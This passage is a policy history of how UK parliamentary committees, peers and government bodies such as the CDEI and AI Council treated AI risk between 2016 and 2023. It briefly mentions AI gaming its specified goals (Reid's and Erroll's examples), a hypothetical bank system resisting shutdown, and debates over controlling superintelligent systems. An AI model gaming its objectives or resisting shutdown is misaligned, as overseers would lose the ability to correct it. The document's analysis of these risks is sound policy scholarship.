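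The peers came close to the problem of misalignment when they considered liability. They could foresee AI systems causing harm through malfunction or mistaken decisions, particularly "when an algorithm learns and evolves of its own accord". They asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law and recommends reforms, whether existing law could deal with such cases. Witnesses had disagreed about this. Chris Reed, a law professor, was confident that the law would determine whether somebody was liable. Karen Yeung, another law professor, agreed that a court would have to find an answer, but said that by then "somebody will have been harmed already".

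Yeung's objection matters more as the possible harm grows. If a driverless car injures a pedestrian, a court can make someone pay compensation, and the prospect of paying encourages manufacturers to be careful. Compensation and deterrence both become unreliable when the harm could exceed everything a company owns, and no court could compensate anyone for an existential catastrophe. The committee did not extend the argument to such harms because it was thinking of mortgages, medical diagnoses and cars.

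The Leverhulme researchers also warned of an "AI arms race", in which countries would compete to develop more sophisticated systems and might disregard safety and ethics. Such competition is one reason to worry about advanced AI, because a developer that stops to solve a control problem may lose its lead to one that does not. The peers cited the warning alongside Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and treated the matter as one of international relations. They recommended that the government convene a global summit with other leading AI countries to agree norms for the design, development, regulation and deployment of AI. Britain hosted a summit five years later, but it was specifically about safety, a narrower subject than the peers had proposed.

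### The definition of autonomous weapons

The committee criticised the government most over weapons. The Ministry of Defence distinguished between automated and autonomous systems. It said an automated system follows predefined rules and so behaves predictably, while an autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. In September 2017 the ministry said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that such weapons were unlikely to exist for many years, if ever.

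Other governments set a much lower threshold for autonomy. The American definition covers any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Witnesses discussed the Israeli Harpy drone, which can circle over an area and select a target to attack. The Harpy would be autonomous under the American definition but presumably automated under the British one, since nobody claimed that it understood its commander's intentions. Britain could therefore build a similar weapon without breaking its promise.

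Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield, told the committee that the ministry's definition was so demanding that it was effectively meaningless. The committee agreed that Britain was "clearly out of step" and warned of "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". It asked the government to convene military and AI experts and bring the definition into line with other countries' within eight months. It took no position on an international ban, which the government opposed.

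The dispute concerned weapons already in use or close to it, so it had little to do with advanced AI risk. However, the ministry's definition describes something like the kind of system people worry about with AGI, one that would understand what its commander wanted and work out its own way to achieve it. The peers thought the wording could even imply some degree of sentience. Defence officials had described a very capable machine and promised not to turn it into a weapon, but they seem to have done so mainly to keep simpler weapons out of the category.

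### The five principles

The committee proposed five principles as the basis for an ethical code that every industry could share. The first was that AI should serve the common good, and the second was that it should be intelligible and fair. The third was that it should not be used to diminish people's privacy or their rights over data. The fourth was that all citizens should have the education they need to flourish alongside AI, and the fifth was that AI should never have the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings.

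The peers offered the code as a shared ethical framework for AI in use, and they had dismissed superintelligence a page or so earlier. But the code's last principle sounds like a response to advanced AI risk, and some readers took it that way. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn’t turn on us?* (2018) called it the report's main recommendation and presented the code as a way to reduce the risk of AI outstripping human intelligence. Nothing in the committee's summary supports this reading.

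The wording also limits the rule. The committee said that such power should never be "vested" in AI, which only forbids people to hand it over. A designer who programs a chatbot to deceive pensioners would break the rule, and so would an army that lets a drone choose whom to kill. But the imaginary bank's system acquired the power to resist a shutdown by itself, although its managers never gave it that power. Applying the rule there would require showing in advance that a system could not acquire such power, and the MPs' witnesses in 2016 knew of no general method even for simpler checks.

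The code's rule that nobody should ever give a machine autonomous power to destroy people gave the peers a strong reason to support a ban on autonomous weapons, but they did not call for one. The code had no legal force. The committee thought it might "underpin regulation" later, but considered AI-specific regulation inappropriate for the time being.

The committee thought that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors, and that the new Office for AI and Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation should look for gaps between them. This arrangement suits a program that reads X-rays or approves loans, because a health or financial regulator already supervises the people who use it, but a general-purpose system has no obvious supervisor of this kind. Matt Hancock, the minister responsible for digital policy, cited the fertility authority that resulted from Warnock's inquiry as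 an example for the ethics centre, but said that the centre would not be a regulator. Ministers had thus adopted part of the Warnock model without the legal powers that had attracted the researchers who proposed it in 2016.

### Did the committee miss the main danger?

The Entrepreneurs Network, a London think tank, criticised the committee's report within days. Its commentary, *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), quoted the committee's sentence about mundane risks and objected that the peers had omitted superintelligent machines. It asked sarcastically what sort of fantasist would fear such machines, then named Stephen Hawking, who had died the month before. The objection is slightly unfair, since the peers did mention the subject and give their opinion of it, though they offered no argument for that opinion.

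Much supports the peers' judgement. AI systems in 2018 were narrow, and experts disagreed about whether general AI was decades away or further. The committee had nine months to examine AI's economic, ethical and social effects, and it made 74 recommendations, many of which a department could carry out. Some of its nearer-term concerns were also well chosen. The report begins with an imagined day in which an MP denies making the remarks shown in a video and says that somebody has copied her face into it. The transformer, the design behind later language models, had appeared only in June 2017, the month in which the Lords appointed the committee, so peers could not reasonably have been expected to recognise its importance.

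The government's change of mind in 2023 does not prove them wrong either, because ministers can overestimate a danger as well as underestimate it.

"Little to no progress" describes the past, and the argument for early work does not depend on recent progress. To answer Cotton-Barratt, who had put that argument to the MPs, the committee would have had to say that the danger was too improbable to justify the work, that researchers could safely start later, or that nobody could do useful work yet. There are respectable arguments for each position, but the peers made none of them and relied on the remoteness of the threat.

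The committee could have expressed doubt without dismissing the subject. In 2024 another Lords committee, on communications and digital policy, described how people might gradually hand control to systems they did not understand. According to a peer's speech in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, that committee gave existential risk a "non-zero likelihood" but did not expect it to materialise within three years. The 2024 committee had seen much more capable AI, but a similar statement with a longer timescale would have fitted the evidence in 2018 and taken no more than a paragraph.

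The peers were probably right about which subjects deserved most of their report, but they had weak grounds for implying that the other risks were not real. They could have recommended funding a small amount of research on controlling more capable systems. That would have been consistent with nearly everything else they wrote, and ministers would have had to respond to it.

### The government's reply and the Lords debate

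The government replied on 28 June 2018, a little over two months after the report, in a paper with the same main title, *AI in the UK* (2018). The committee had made no recommendation about advanced AI risk for ministers to accept or reject.

When the Lords debated the report on 19 November, Clement-Jones called the government's reply "a mixed scorecard", according to Hansard (2018), the official record of parliamentary debates. Ministers had accepted that keeping the public's trust required an ethical approach, and had committed to a national retraining scheme. But the Department for Education had been defensive about skills, and the Ministry of Defence had relied on its existing definition of autonomous weapons, which Clement-Jones said no other country shared. He found this "deeply worrying", especially as Britain appeared to be developing autonomous drones.

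In his speech, he treated concern about advanced AI risk as a position the committee had rejected. He described a media background of "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction" on one side and blind optimism on the other. He said the committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk" but was not blindly optimistic either, and that it believed people could avoid the risks of AI or reduce their impact. The same day, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson had drawn a similar contrast in PoliticsHome's *The future of Artificial Intelligence*, between Musk, who thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Mark Zuckerberg, who was excited about it. This contrast made it easy to present the committee as sensible, because almost any position would look moderate between those two. It also reduced the case for concern to one businessman's opinion, although the committee had received evidence from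 three research centres that studied the subject.

Much of the early debate concerned data, jobs and broadband. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the committee, praised Warnock's work on reproductive technology because it had involved the public, and warned that without similar engagement people could reject AI as they had genetically modified crops. He wanted the public to hear about AI's risks and to accept the technology, whereas the long-term researchers had valued Warnock's example for its early scrutiny.

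When the committee visited DeepMind, staff said that Google, the company's owner, had undertaken to keep DeepMind's health business within DeepMind and in London. Google absorbed that business the week before the debate. Clive Hollick, a Labour member, raised this because he was worried about patient records, but the episode also shows how little a select committee can rely on a company's assurances when it has no power to enforce them. An assurance about the safe development of AGI would have had the same weakness.

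The astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, opened his speech in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018) by calling the report "timely and balanced", and said that AI was "still at the baby stage". Peers usually begin with compliments, so this isn't strong evidence that he agreed with the report's judgement on superintelligence. Like other peers and MPs, he also made wider efforts to warn Parliament about catastrophic risk.

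### The follow-up of 2020

The select committee no longer existed, so the Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's select committees, examined what the government had done about the AI committee's recommendations. It published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* on 18 December 2020. According to a UK Parliament notice (2020), the main conclusions, neither of which mentioned advanced AI risk, were that the government should coordinate its AI policy better and move from deciding what the ethics of AI were to putting them into practice.

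In 2020, after the first report, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write simple computer code without separate training for each task. It was a long way from AGI, but it made a strict division between narrow and general AI harder to maintain and gave good reason to reconsider the statement that there had been little to no progress.

A follow-up was a poor occasion to raise advanced AI risk because it starts from the original report's recommendations. The peers of 2018 had recommended nothing on the subject, so their successors had no promise to check and no department to question. The House then waited another 17 months to debate the follow-up. According to Hansard (2022), Clement-Jones introduced the debate on 25 May 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

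## The Office for AI, the AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The Lords committee expected the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to look for gaps between Britain's regulators. Ministers were also setting up an AI Council to advise them on AI policy in general. These three bodies were the obvious place for any officials who might work full-time on advanced AI risk before 2023.

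### From an industry review to three bodies

In January 2017 the government identified AI as a major opportunity for British industry, and in March it announced a review of how to expand the sector. Wendy Hall, later one of the first witnesses before the Lords committee, led the review with Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of BenevolentTech. They published *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK* on 15 October. The UK government (2017) presented their proposals as a way to spread AI across the economy, for uses such as scheduling hospital operations and hiring self-driving cars.

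Hall and Pesenti proposed ways to train more specialists, strengthen the institutions that supported AI and make data easier to obtain. Machine learning needs large datasets, but for commercial or legal reasons many organisations will not share theirs. The review therefore suggested data trusts, agreements that set out each party's rights and duties before they share data.

In the November 2017 Budget, the Chancellor promised over £75 million for the review's main recommendations, new AI fellowships and the first 450 PhD places, according to a summary by the lawyers Moyle and Davis (2017). He also announced the CDEI, which would "enable and ensure safe, ethical and ground-breaking innovation" in AI and data. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published the announcement on its website (CSER (2017)) with a welcome from Stephen Cave of its sister organisation, the Leverhulme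 Centre. Cave said they had "long been supporters of such a Centre", so some researchers close to the long-term debate had hopes for it.

In the same month the government published its Industrial Strategy, a white paper that made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges". A sector deal followed in April 2018, in which government and industry each promised measures to raise productivity. *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018), from the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), put the package at up to £0.95 billion. This included up to £603 million in newly allocated funding and up to £342 million from existing budgets, both including money from companies and universities. Most of the commitments concerned research, skills, data and broadband. The one closest to the control problem was probably a plan for guidance on explaining decisions made with AI.

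The Office for AI and the AI Council existed mainly to carry out this deal, but the CDEI had a longer history. The British Academy linked it to a June 2017 call by the academy and the Royal Society for a national body to oversee data governance. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) also credited a Conservative manifesto promise, and listed the 2016 Commons report among the documents that had shaped its plans.

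| | Office for AI | AI Council | CDEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal standing** | Civil service unit with no statute | Expert committee with no statute | Advisory committee with no statute |
| **Department** | BEIS and DCMS jointly | Served by the Office for AI | DCMS |
| **Leading figures** | Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, adviser | Tabitha Goldstaub, chair; Wendy Hall, skills champion | Roger Taylor, chair from 2018 to 2021 |
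| **Staff** | Civil servants | Independent members | 3 in 2018, 46 in 2021 |
| **Budget** | No separate sum in the Sector Deal | No separate sum in the Sector Deal | £2.5 million in 2019/20, £4.5 million in 2021/22 |
| **Main task** | Deliver the Sector Deal and promote the use of AI | Lead and advise on the growth of the sector | Advise on how to govern data and AI |

### The Centre's remit

In June 2018 DCMS opened a 12-week public consultation on the CDEI. *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) proposed six areas of work: targeting people using data about them, fairness, transparency, liability, access to data, and intellectual property. None was about losing control of a system. The transparency section asked to what extent people should "retain human control over decision-making", but the question concerned decisions that nobody could explain, such as the rejection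 of a job application.

The consultation also contained a passage that could have covered advanced AI risk. Officials wanted the centre to anticipate longer-term issues, particularly those that "require intervention or action today" to reduce risk later. Owen Cotton-Barratt had made much the same argument to MPs in 2016. Some respondents feared that a body trying to anticipate the harms of future technologies would recommend rules that stifled innovation. Ministers kept the function anyway, and their reply to the consultation, DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), called it central to the centre's role.

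The centre was therefore allowed to look at the long term, but had little freedom to choose its subjects. Its chair had to agree each year's programme with the Secretary of State. Ministers had already commissioned its first two studies, one on the use of data to shape what people see online and the other on bias in algorithms. Many respondents wanted it to start with problems that needed immediate action, and suggested data monopolies, predictive policing, political campaigning and automated recruitment.

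The CDEI's terms of reference also required it to consider industry's interests. The MPs who proposed a commission in 2016 wanted it to advise on any rules needed to limit AI's progression. DCMS told the CDEI to take account of Britain's "attractiveness as a place to invest", and a minister quoted in a UK government news story presented it as a way to unlock data that companies were reluctant to share. Some charities and academics worried that the CDEI was too close to business to challenge unethical practice, and some companies complained that its remit included too much ethics.

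Officials had also decided that rules should usually apply to particular uses of AI rather than to the technology itself, as the Royal Society (2017) had recommended in its response to the Budget. Like the Lords committee's reliance on existing regulators, this approach was better suited to specific uses, such as loan decisions, than to general-purpose systems, because a developer could make a general-purpose system dangerously capable before anyone had chosen a use for it.

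### The reviews of targeting and bias

The centre published 12 reports in about its first two years, according to CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021). The two largest were the studies ministers had commissioned. The first, published in February 2020, covered personalised advertising and social media recommendation systems. The centre wanted a regulator with powers to audit those algorithms, and its staff later claimed that the government had adopted the spirit of this proposal in its draft Online Safety Bill.

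The second, in November 2020, examined bias in policing, local government, financial services and recruitment. An algorithm can obscure who is responsible for an unfair decision, because a manager may blame the software and its supplier may blame the data. The centre said that an organisation remains accountable for a decision whether an algorithm or a team of people makes it. It also called for more openness about algorithms in the public sector, and later helped the Cabinet Office develop a standard for this. Like the Lords committee, it preferred strengthening existing regulators to creating a single regulator for AI.

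This was useful work on harms already happening, but accountability achieves little once managers can no longer overrule or withdraw a system, as in the imaginary bank example.

### How the AI Barometer ranked risks

The centre used the AI Barometer to try to set priorities across the whole field, so advanced AI risk was more likely to appear there than in a study of bias. The CDEI (2020) published the first edition in June 2020, covering criminal justice, financial services, health and social care, digital and social media, and energy and utilities. Staff searched policy papers and academic literature and interviewed experts. They found about 25 risks in each sector and described each in a sentence or two.

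A panel of 25 to 30 people from government, regulators, industry, universities and civil society then assessed each sector's list. Ranking all 25 statements at once in an online survey would have been unmanageable, so the centre showed each panellist two at a time and asked which was more likely, or which would have more impact. Their combined choices produced one ranking for likelihood and another for impact, which the panels then discussed in workshops.

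The centre chose this method because people generally find it easier to compare two things than to give each a score. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse one risk is than another. A risk ranks one place above the next whether it would do twice as much harm or a million times as much. A catastrophe that came top for impact and bottom for likelihood would rank near the middle overall, even if its expected harm (its probability multiplied by the damage) were greater than that of everything else on the list. The centre did consider likelihood and impact separately, so an attentive reader might still have noticed such a risk.

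The rules for compiling the lists made AGI unlikely to appear on them. Staff looked for risks from AI in use that were apparent over the next three years in one of the five sectors. Few forecasters in 2020 expected AGI by 2023, and anyone who did would have struggled to assign it to a single sector, such as energy or criminal justice.

The risks that ranked highly across sectors were algorithmic bias, decisions that nobody could explain, regulators without enough resources, the failure of consent to data collection, and the loss of public trust. Within sectors, the panels were concerned about facial recognition, false health information, political advertising based on personal data, and households that could not use smart energy products. No long-term or catastrophic risk from AI appears among these leading risks. The closest is cyberattacks on the AI systems of financial firms. Staff had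 tried to include every "apparent and credible" risk and leave the panels to judge it. A panel may therefore have considered a more extreme risk and ranked it low, but the three-year limit makes this doubtful.

For the second edition in 2021, the centre chose recruitment and workforce management, education, and transport and logistics because the pandemic had severely affected them (CDEI's *AI Barometer 2021* (2021)). It convened over 80 panellists, again used a comparative survey, and commissioned a poll of 965 businesses (CDEI's *New research reveals the most pressing opportunities and barriers to trustworthy innovation*). The report was again divided by sector, which left no natural place for a danger common to all sectors.

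### The roadmap for AI assurance

In 2021 the centre turned to assurance, which means giving people outside an organisation reliable grounds to trust what it does. An auditor does this for a company's accounts. An assurance firm might test a recruitment program for bias and report the results to an employer who wants to buy it. The centre's staff found a few companies offering such services, but no agreement on how to assess whether a use of AI was "fair, safe or otherwise acceptable". Later that year they published a roadmap showing how the assurance market should develop.

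The centre's work on assurance came closest to the later interest in AI safety. Anyone who wants to know whether a powerful model will behave dangerously also needs tests, standards and testers who do not depend on the developer. Auditors can check a company's accounts because they know what correct accounts look like. The MPs' witnesses in 2016 knew of no equivalent for systems that learn, and the centre could not create one by encouraging firms to sell checks. The centre expected assurance to reduce the legal and reputational risk of using AI, and so make buyers more confident.

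### What became of the statutory plan

The government had intended the CDEI to become a more powerful body. In June 2018 DCMS promised to seek a statutory footing for the centre "as soon as possible" and called this critical to its independence and authority. Officials suggested the centre might need the power to request information from businesses, regulators and public bodies. It could then have asked a company like DeepMind what it was building and how it tested it.

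By November 2018 DCMS was more cautious about the promise. It still wanted the centre to become a statutory body, but only at the "earliest appropriate opportunity", subject to approvals and parliamentary time. Until then the centre would be an advisory committee staffed by the department's civil servants. There was a reasonable case for waiting, since most respondents wanted ministers to test the centre's functions before Parliament fixed them in law.

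When the first chair and board finished their terms in July 2021, the centre's staff described its achievements and plans in detail without mentioning the statutory footing. Parliament never passed a law to establish the centre. The government had therefore made a commitment on the fourth measure of attention, a legal duty or power, and let it lapse, much as it had with the robotics leadership council. The centre could still publish advice, and DCMS had promised to answer its substantive recommendations within six months, but no company had to cooperate with it.

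### The Office for AI and the AI Council's Roadmap

BEIS told the Office for AI to carry out the Sector Deal and report regularly to the AI Council. The office also acted as the council's secretariat. Ministers would also question it on its progress. This was a workable way to run a growth programme, but it meant that those checking the office's performance were mostly interested in delivery. DCMS described the office's mission as the "responsible and innovative uptake of AI technologies".

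In its June 2018 reply to the Lords committee, the UK government gave the three bodies the further tasks of creating data trusts together and, as appropriate, consulting the Law Commission about liability for AI's mistakes. WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) also reports that ministers thought too much emphasis on transparency might deter development, and that transparency could be prohibitively difficult for systems based on deep learning. The government treated this difficulty as a reason to ask for less transparency, while researchers who worried about advanced AI saw it as a reason for more caution.

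Hassabis's role as adviser linked the Office for AI to a company whose founders had discussed safety with MPs in 2016. The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) listed the role simply as part of an effort to improve the business environment, and his title does not show what he advised on.

The AI Council was slow to start. BEIS had scheduled its first meeting for the second quarter of 2018, but in November DCMS still described the council in the future tense. Goldstaub was chair by the time the UK government published *AI Sector Deal One Year On* in 2019. In January 2021 the council produced its most important document, the AI Roadmap, an independent report with recommendations on the government's strategic direction for AI. The council then advised the Office for AI on the national strategy published that September.

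The Office for AI's draft of that strategy included a sentence on non-aligned AGI. The council's advisory role is weak evidence that it asked for the sentence. Hall is unlikely to have asked for it. In 2023 she told peers that AI would not destroy humanity "in our lifetimes" and that she cared more about regulating facial recognition than about managing the risks of generative AI.

### What happened to the three bodies after 2022

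The government disbanded the AI Council in May or June 2023, according to Hall's testimony in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). She said the CDEI's board was "quietly let go" in August, though a notice on the CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2020) gives the date as 9 September. The centre continued to operate, and the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024. The Office for AI still existed in October 2023. Hall had heard that it had grown much larger and was working mainly on the AI safety summit, but she no longer received official updates.

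One interpretation is that these bodies prepared the government for its turn to AI safety. By 2023 the Office for AI had spent five years dealing with companies, regulators and other departments, and the CDEI had convened experts and considered independent tests. When the Prime Minister wanted a summit, the government already had officials who could help organise one. Jeremy Silver, who ran the innovation centre Digital Catapult, told the same hearing that officials in other areas of AI had left their usual work to help organise it.

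The other interpretation is that ministers had designed these bodies to promote ethics and adoption, and had to bypass them after becoming interested in more dangerous systems. Ministers created a new taskforce for that work in 2023 and within months had dismissed both groups of outside advisers. Hall is not a neutral witness, since she had lost her seat on the council, but the closure of the CDEI's board supports her account.

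The second interpretation explains more. The government kept its civil servants and dismissed its advisers, which suggests that it valued the bodies' administrative experience more than their judgement about AI. None of the CDEI's major reports had dealt with the control of systems more capable than people, so it had no research on the subject to offer. Ministers were largely responsible for this, because they had approved its programme every year and could have asked for such work through its horizon-scanning function. They may also have wanted a taskforce because it could act faster or recruit technical specialists more easily than an ordinary part of a department.

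Hall did not want the taskforce to take over the council's work. She thought the taskforce's focus on safety and national security was good but very narrow, and that broadening it would be a mistake. She asked instead for a new AI council, perhaps with different members, to "hold the Government's feet to the fire" on the rest of the national strategy.

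## MPs and peers who raised catastrophic AI risk

Ministers had not asked their new advisory bodies to study advanced AI risk, but individual MPs and peers could still raise it. They can question ministers, speak in debates, propose amendments and introduce bills without a committee's agreement. Peers don't face elections, so they are also freer to spend time on dangers that voters haven't raised. Those who touched on advanced AI risk included an astronomer, a sociologist, a bishop and a former defence secretary.

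### Who was responsible

In February 2017, the Lords debated an amendment that would have let Ofcom, the communications regulator, evaluate algorithms and publish the results. Peter Forster, the Bishop of Chester, expected computing power to keep doubling every two years and AI to become more potent in the hands of terrorists. He asked, "Where is this owned in the corridors of government?" (Church in Parliament, *Digital Economy Bill*, 2017).

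Peta Buscombe replied for the government that algorithms had too many uses for one set of rules, that companies had legitimate reasons to keep them secret, and that people would soon have a right to object to some automated decisions about them. She did not name a department or official in the passage that Church in Parliament quotes.

Forster was worried about misuse and didn't mention AGI. But his question is harder to answer for advanced AI risk than for the examples he had in mind. The transport department can take charge of driverless cars and the Home Office of terrorism, but no department has an obvious claim to a general-purpose system that nobody can control. By the end of 2018 ministers could have named three new AI bodies in reply, though none was working on that problem.

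### General AI in the debate of November 2018

When the Lords debated the AI committee's report on 19 November 2018, four of the 22 speakers recorded in Hansard considered machines that might equal or exceed people in general intelligence: the Bishop of Oxford, Anthony Giddens, Martin Rees and John Reid. That count excludes speakers who only mentioned films or other people's fears, such as Ranbir Suri, who regretted that the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films had given AI a bad name. Nobody used the word "superintelligence" or spoke of human extinction. Matt Ridley, the committee's most openly sceptical member, was abroad.

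Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, said that when he first took an interest in AI, he lay awake worrying about conscious machines, killer robots and AGI. During the inquiry, he began to lie awake worrying about what AI was already doing to politics and jobs. His image of AI changed from the Terminator to a supermarket loyalty card that silently collects data. He said of his earlier fears, "We are probably more than a generation away from those risks."

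If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Croft expected AGI after the mid-2040s, close to the dates in the surveys Owen Cotton-Barratt had cited to MPs. But Cotton-Barratt had wanted research to begin early, while Croft thought the delay was a reason to deal with other things first. Croft was a founding member of the CDEI's board and served for three years, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford speaks in a debate on artificial intelligence* (2022). At least one board member had therefore thought about AGI and decided that present harms were more pressing.

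The committee on which Giddens had sat found little to no progress towards general AI. Giddens went further, telling the House that there were "good logical reasons why this will never happen", but he did not say what they were. In the same speech he said people would be in real trouble if weapons escaped their direct control, so he evidently thought machines could become dangerous without general intelligence. In July 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he told peers that in several years of studying AI "we have never seen anything like this" (Hansard, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He was describing the speed of change, which does not contradict a logical argument against general AI but shows that he had been surprised.

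Rees came closest to describing the danger. He explained that computers learn games by playing millions of them and learn to recognise faces from millions of images, but that to learn about human behaviour a machine would have to observe real people in real time. He thought machines might never overcome this barrier. If they did, he said, people would come to see them as truly intelligent, and their much faster thoughts "could then give them advantages over us". He reported that DeepMind's staff had become more bullish after their program AlphaGo Zero reached a goal years earlier than they expected, and that the roboticist Rodney Brooks still considered such projections science fiction.

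This was a few sentences in a speech mostly about privacy, cybercrime and the care of old people. Rees asked the minister whether the earnings of robots could pay for Scandinavian levels of welfare. Clive Brooke, a Labour peer who had read an outline of Rees's work on the prospects for humanity, said that Rees "did not say a great deal on that today". Rees had co-founded a research centre on existential risk and knew the argument as well as anyone in the House. He may have thought a debate about jobs and ethics was the wrong place for it.

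### Machines that game their instructions

Reid, a former defence secretary, gave the debate's fullest account of misalignment, without using the term. He told peers about "specification gaming", in which a learning system solves its assigned problem in a way nobody intended, much as people find ways to cheat. He expected driverless cars to develop bad habits from the goals their makers set. He said putting an idea like "the public good" into a machine's goals was far harder than making the machine intelligent. Michael Osborne had told MPs something similar in 2016.

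Reid wanted people to be accountable for the software they produce. He noted that an auditor signs a company's accounts and that investigators can trace the materials in a building after a disaster, while companies sell most software with a disclaimer that it may not be fit for any purpose. He wanted a record of who had specified, written and tested each program, and a responsible human "parent" for every AI system, even if machines came to exceed human intelligence. Such records would make companies more careful and help investigators find the cause of a failure, but they would not make it easier to write "the public good" into a machine's goals, which by Reid's own account was the harder problem.

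The Earl of Erroll gave a stranger example of the same difficulty. He imagined asking a computer without empathy to fix the finances of the NHS. It would calculate that smokers pay far more in tax than their illnesses cost and die before they need years of care, and it would recommend that more people smoke. Erroll said he made no judgement on the idea, but he also said several good things about smoking. He warned that the more control people handed over for an easier life, the more likely they were to find machines "gaming" the system.

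Oliver Henley, the business minister, organised his reply around data, skills, research and the uptake of AI, and did not address general AI. He came closest when he said that Britain should be ready for a whole range of possibilities over the next 20 or 30 years. He reminded peers that governments had once made a man with a red flag walk in front of each motor car, and had then found that this held the industry back.

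None of the four peers who discussed more capable machines had asked Henley about them, so it would be unfair to say he dodged the subject. A direct question would have obliged officials to draft a position. When a peer asked in December 2025 what the government had done to assess the risks of superintelligent AI, Baroness Lloyd replied in writing that the possibility of such systems "must be taken seriously". Ministers in 2018 would probably have given a less worried answer, but later members could have quoted it back to them.

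### Des Browne and autonomous weapons

Des Browne, another former defence secretary, asked the House to begin a full inquiry at once into weapons that select and attack targets themselves. He spoke only about these weapons, which the AI committee had said deserved a full inquiry and which it had lacked the time to examine properly. Browne was a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that was beginning to collaborate with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and he had visited the centre the week before the debate.

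Ministers had so far deferred to talks in Geneva under a 1980 treaty on excessively cruel weapons. Browne pointed out that for three years running the experts there had failed to agree on how to define an autonomous weapon and had recommended another meeting. He quoted Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher about to attend the talks, who argued that Britain was the leading candidate to give them direction. Browne also complained that members of both Houses had been "largely silent on these issues". Henley said only that the government continued to engage internationally and that he would not want to go much further.

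In April that year, according to Hansard, another minister, Henry Ashton, had told peers in an exchange with Giddens that existing humanitarian law was enough because it had coped with new means of warfare such as submarines and aeroplanes. But a submarine has a crew who decide whom to attack and can stand trial afterwards, and the dispute was about weapons that make that decision without a crew.

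Browne returned to the subject on 25 May 2022, when the inquiry had still not happened but, he said, "may do soon". By July 2023 the Lords had a committee on AI in weapon systems, and UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) lists Tim Clement-Jones among its members. Browne was not solely responsible, since the AI committee had suggested such an inquiry first, and wars and drones had made the subject more urgent. But unlike any of the peers who mentioned general AI in 2018, he had repeatedly asked for something specific that the House had the power to grant.

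### The APPG for Future Generations

Students and researchers at Cambridge founded the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations to make Parliament pay more attention to unborn people. Rees chaired its second meeting, held jointly with the APPG on AI, on how to make AI safe for humans. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* dates the meeting to 19 July 2017, but this is probably a year too early. Joanna Bryson, one of the speakers, posted her statement online in July 2018, and it thanks Avin for discussing a report on malicious uses of AI that was not published until February 2018. If the meeting took place that July, Rees heard the arguments for and against worrying about AGI four months before he spoke about it briefly in the Lords.

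Edward Felten of Princeton, a former deputy chief technology officer at the White House, spoke first. He expected AI to remain narrow and improve steadily, with people coordinating many specialised systems, and he saw no sign of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines rapidly improve themselves. He therefore thought policymakers should worry less about machines seizing control than about people losing it by building systems too complicated and interconnected for anyone to understand or secure. He also feared that people would use machines to attack and oppress each other. He recommended dealing with small problems as they arose, which he saw as the only way to learn how to handle larger ones.

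Nick Bostrom, who had been among the first witnesses before the Lords AI committee, told the meeting there was a very real chance that a superior general AI would emerge within a few decades. He added that even people who thought this unlikely should not ignore the risk. His evidence was deep learning, because the same method can serve for many different problems without people first breaking each one into parts. He set policymakers three challenges:

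- keeping very powerful systems under control, without which he thought it "virtually certain" that they would sooner or later harm humanity
- preventing an arms race between countries or companies
- deciding whether AI systems might themselves deserve moral protection, since people already extend some to laboratory mice

Avin gave the most practical advice. He considered four things that a government might regulate: algorithms, computer hardware, data and talent. He was pessimistic about regulating algorithms because ideas spread too easily. Hardware was more promising, since a few countries hold most of it and could control how people use it, but governments knew very little about what each machine was doing. Governments already regulated data, though not very well. By talent he meant the education and employment of the people who build AI. Avin complained that when the government looked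 at talent at all, it thought about growth and hardly ever about risk. The Sector Deal of April 2018, with its fellowships and PhD places, supports his complaint.

The meeting was informal, and no minister had to reply. But the speakers disagreed about the substance, so parliamentarians who attended heard a much better argument than in the November Lords debate, where peers mostly said how remote they thought general AI was.

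### What Bryson disputed

Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, thought it very unlikely that AI would cause a runaway explosion of intelligence. She argued that intelligence is computation, which is a physical process that takes time, energy and space. A system that can choose between 100 actions at each step has 10,000 possible plans for two steps, and the number of possible 35-move chess games exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. She told the meeting that "Omniscience is not a real threat" because no machine can search all of these possibilities.

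She is right about omniscience, but Bostrom's argument does not require a system to be omniscient. Humans face the same explosion of possibilities and manage by ignoring nearly all of them. A system would be dangerous if it were better than its overseers at choosing which possibilities to examine, and AlphaGo had already shown this ability in the game of Go.

Bostrom spoke after Bryson, so she posted her corrections to his talk alongside her statement. He had apparently cited DeepMind's Go programs as a case of explosive growth that overcame the limits she described. Bryson answered that Felten and the researcher Miles Brundage had plotted the results and found that progress at Go was linear. Anyone who followed the line could have predicted to within a few months when a program would overtake people. She also doubted that the technique would work outside games, which are designed to be fun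 for people. She did not expect anyone to combine every human skill in one system and "give it the same motivations that apes have".

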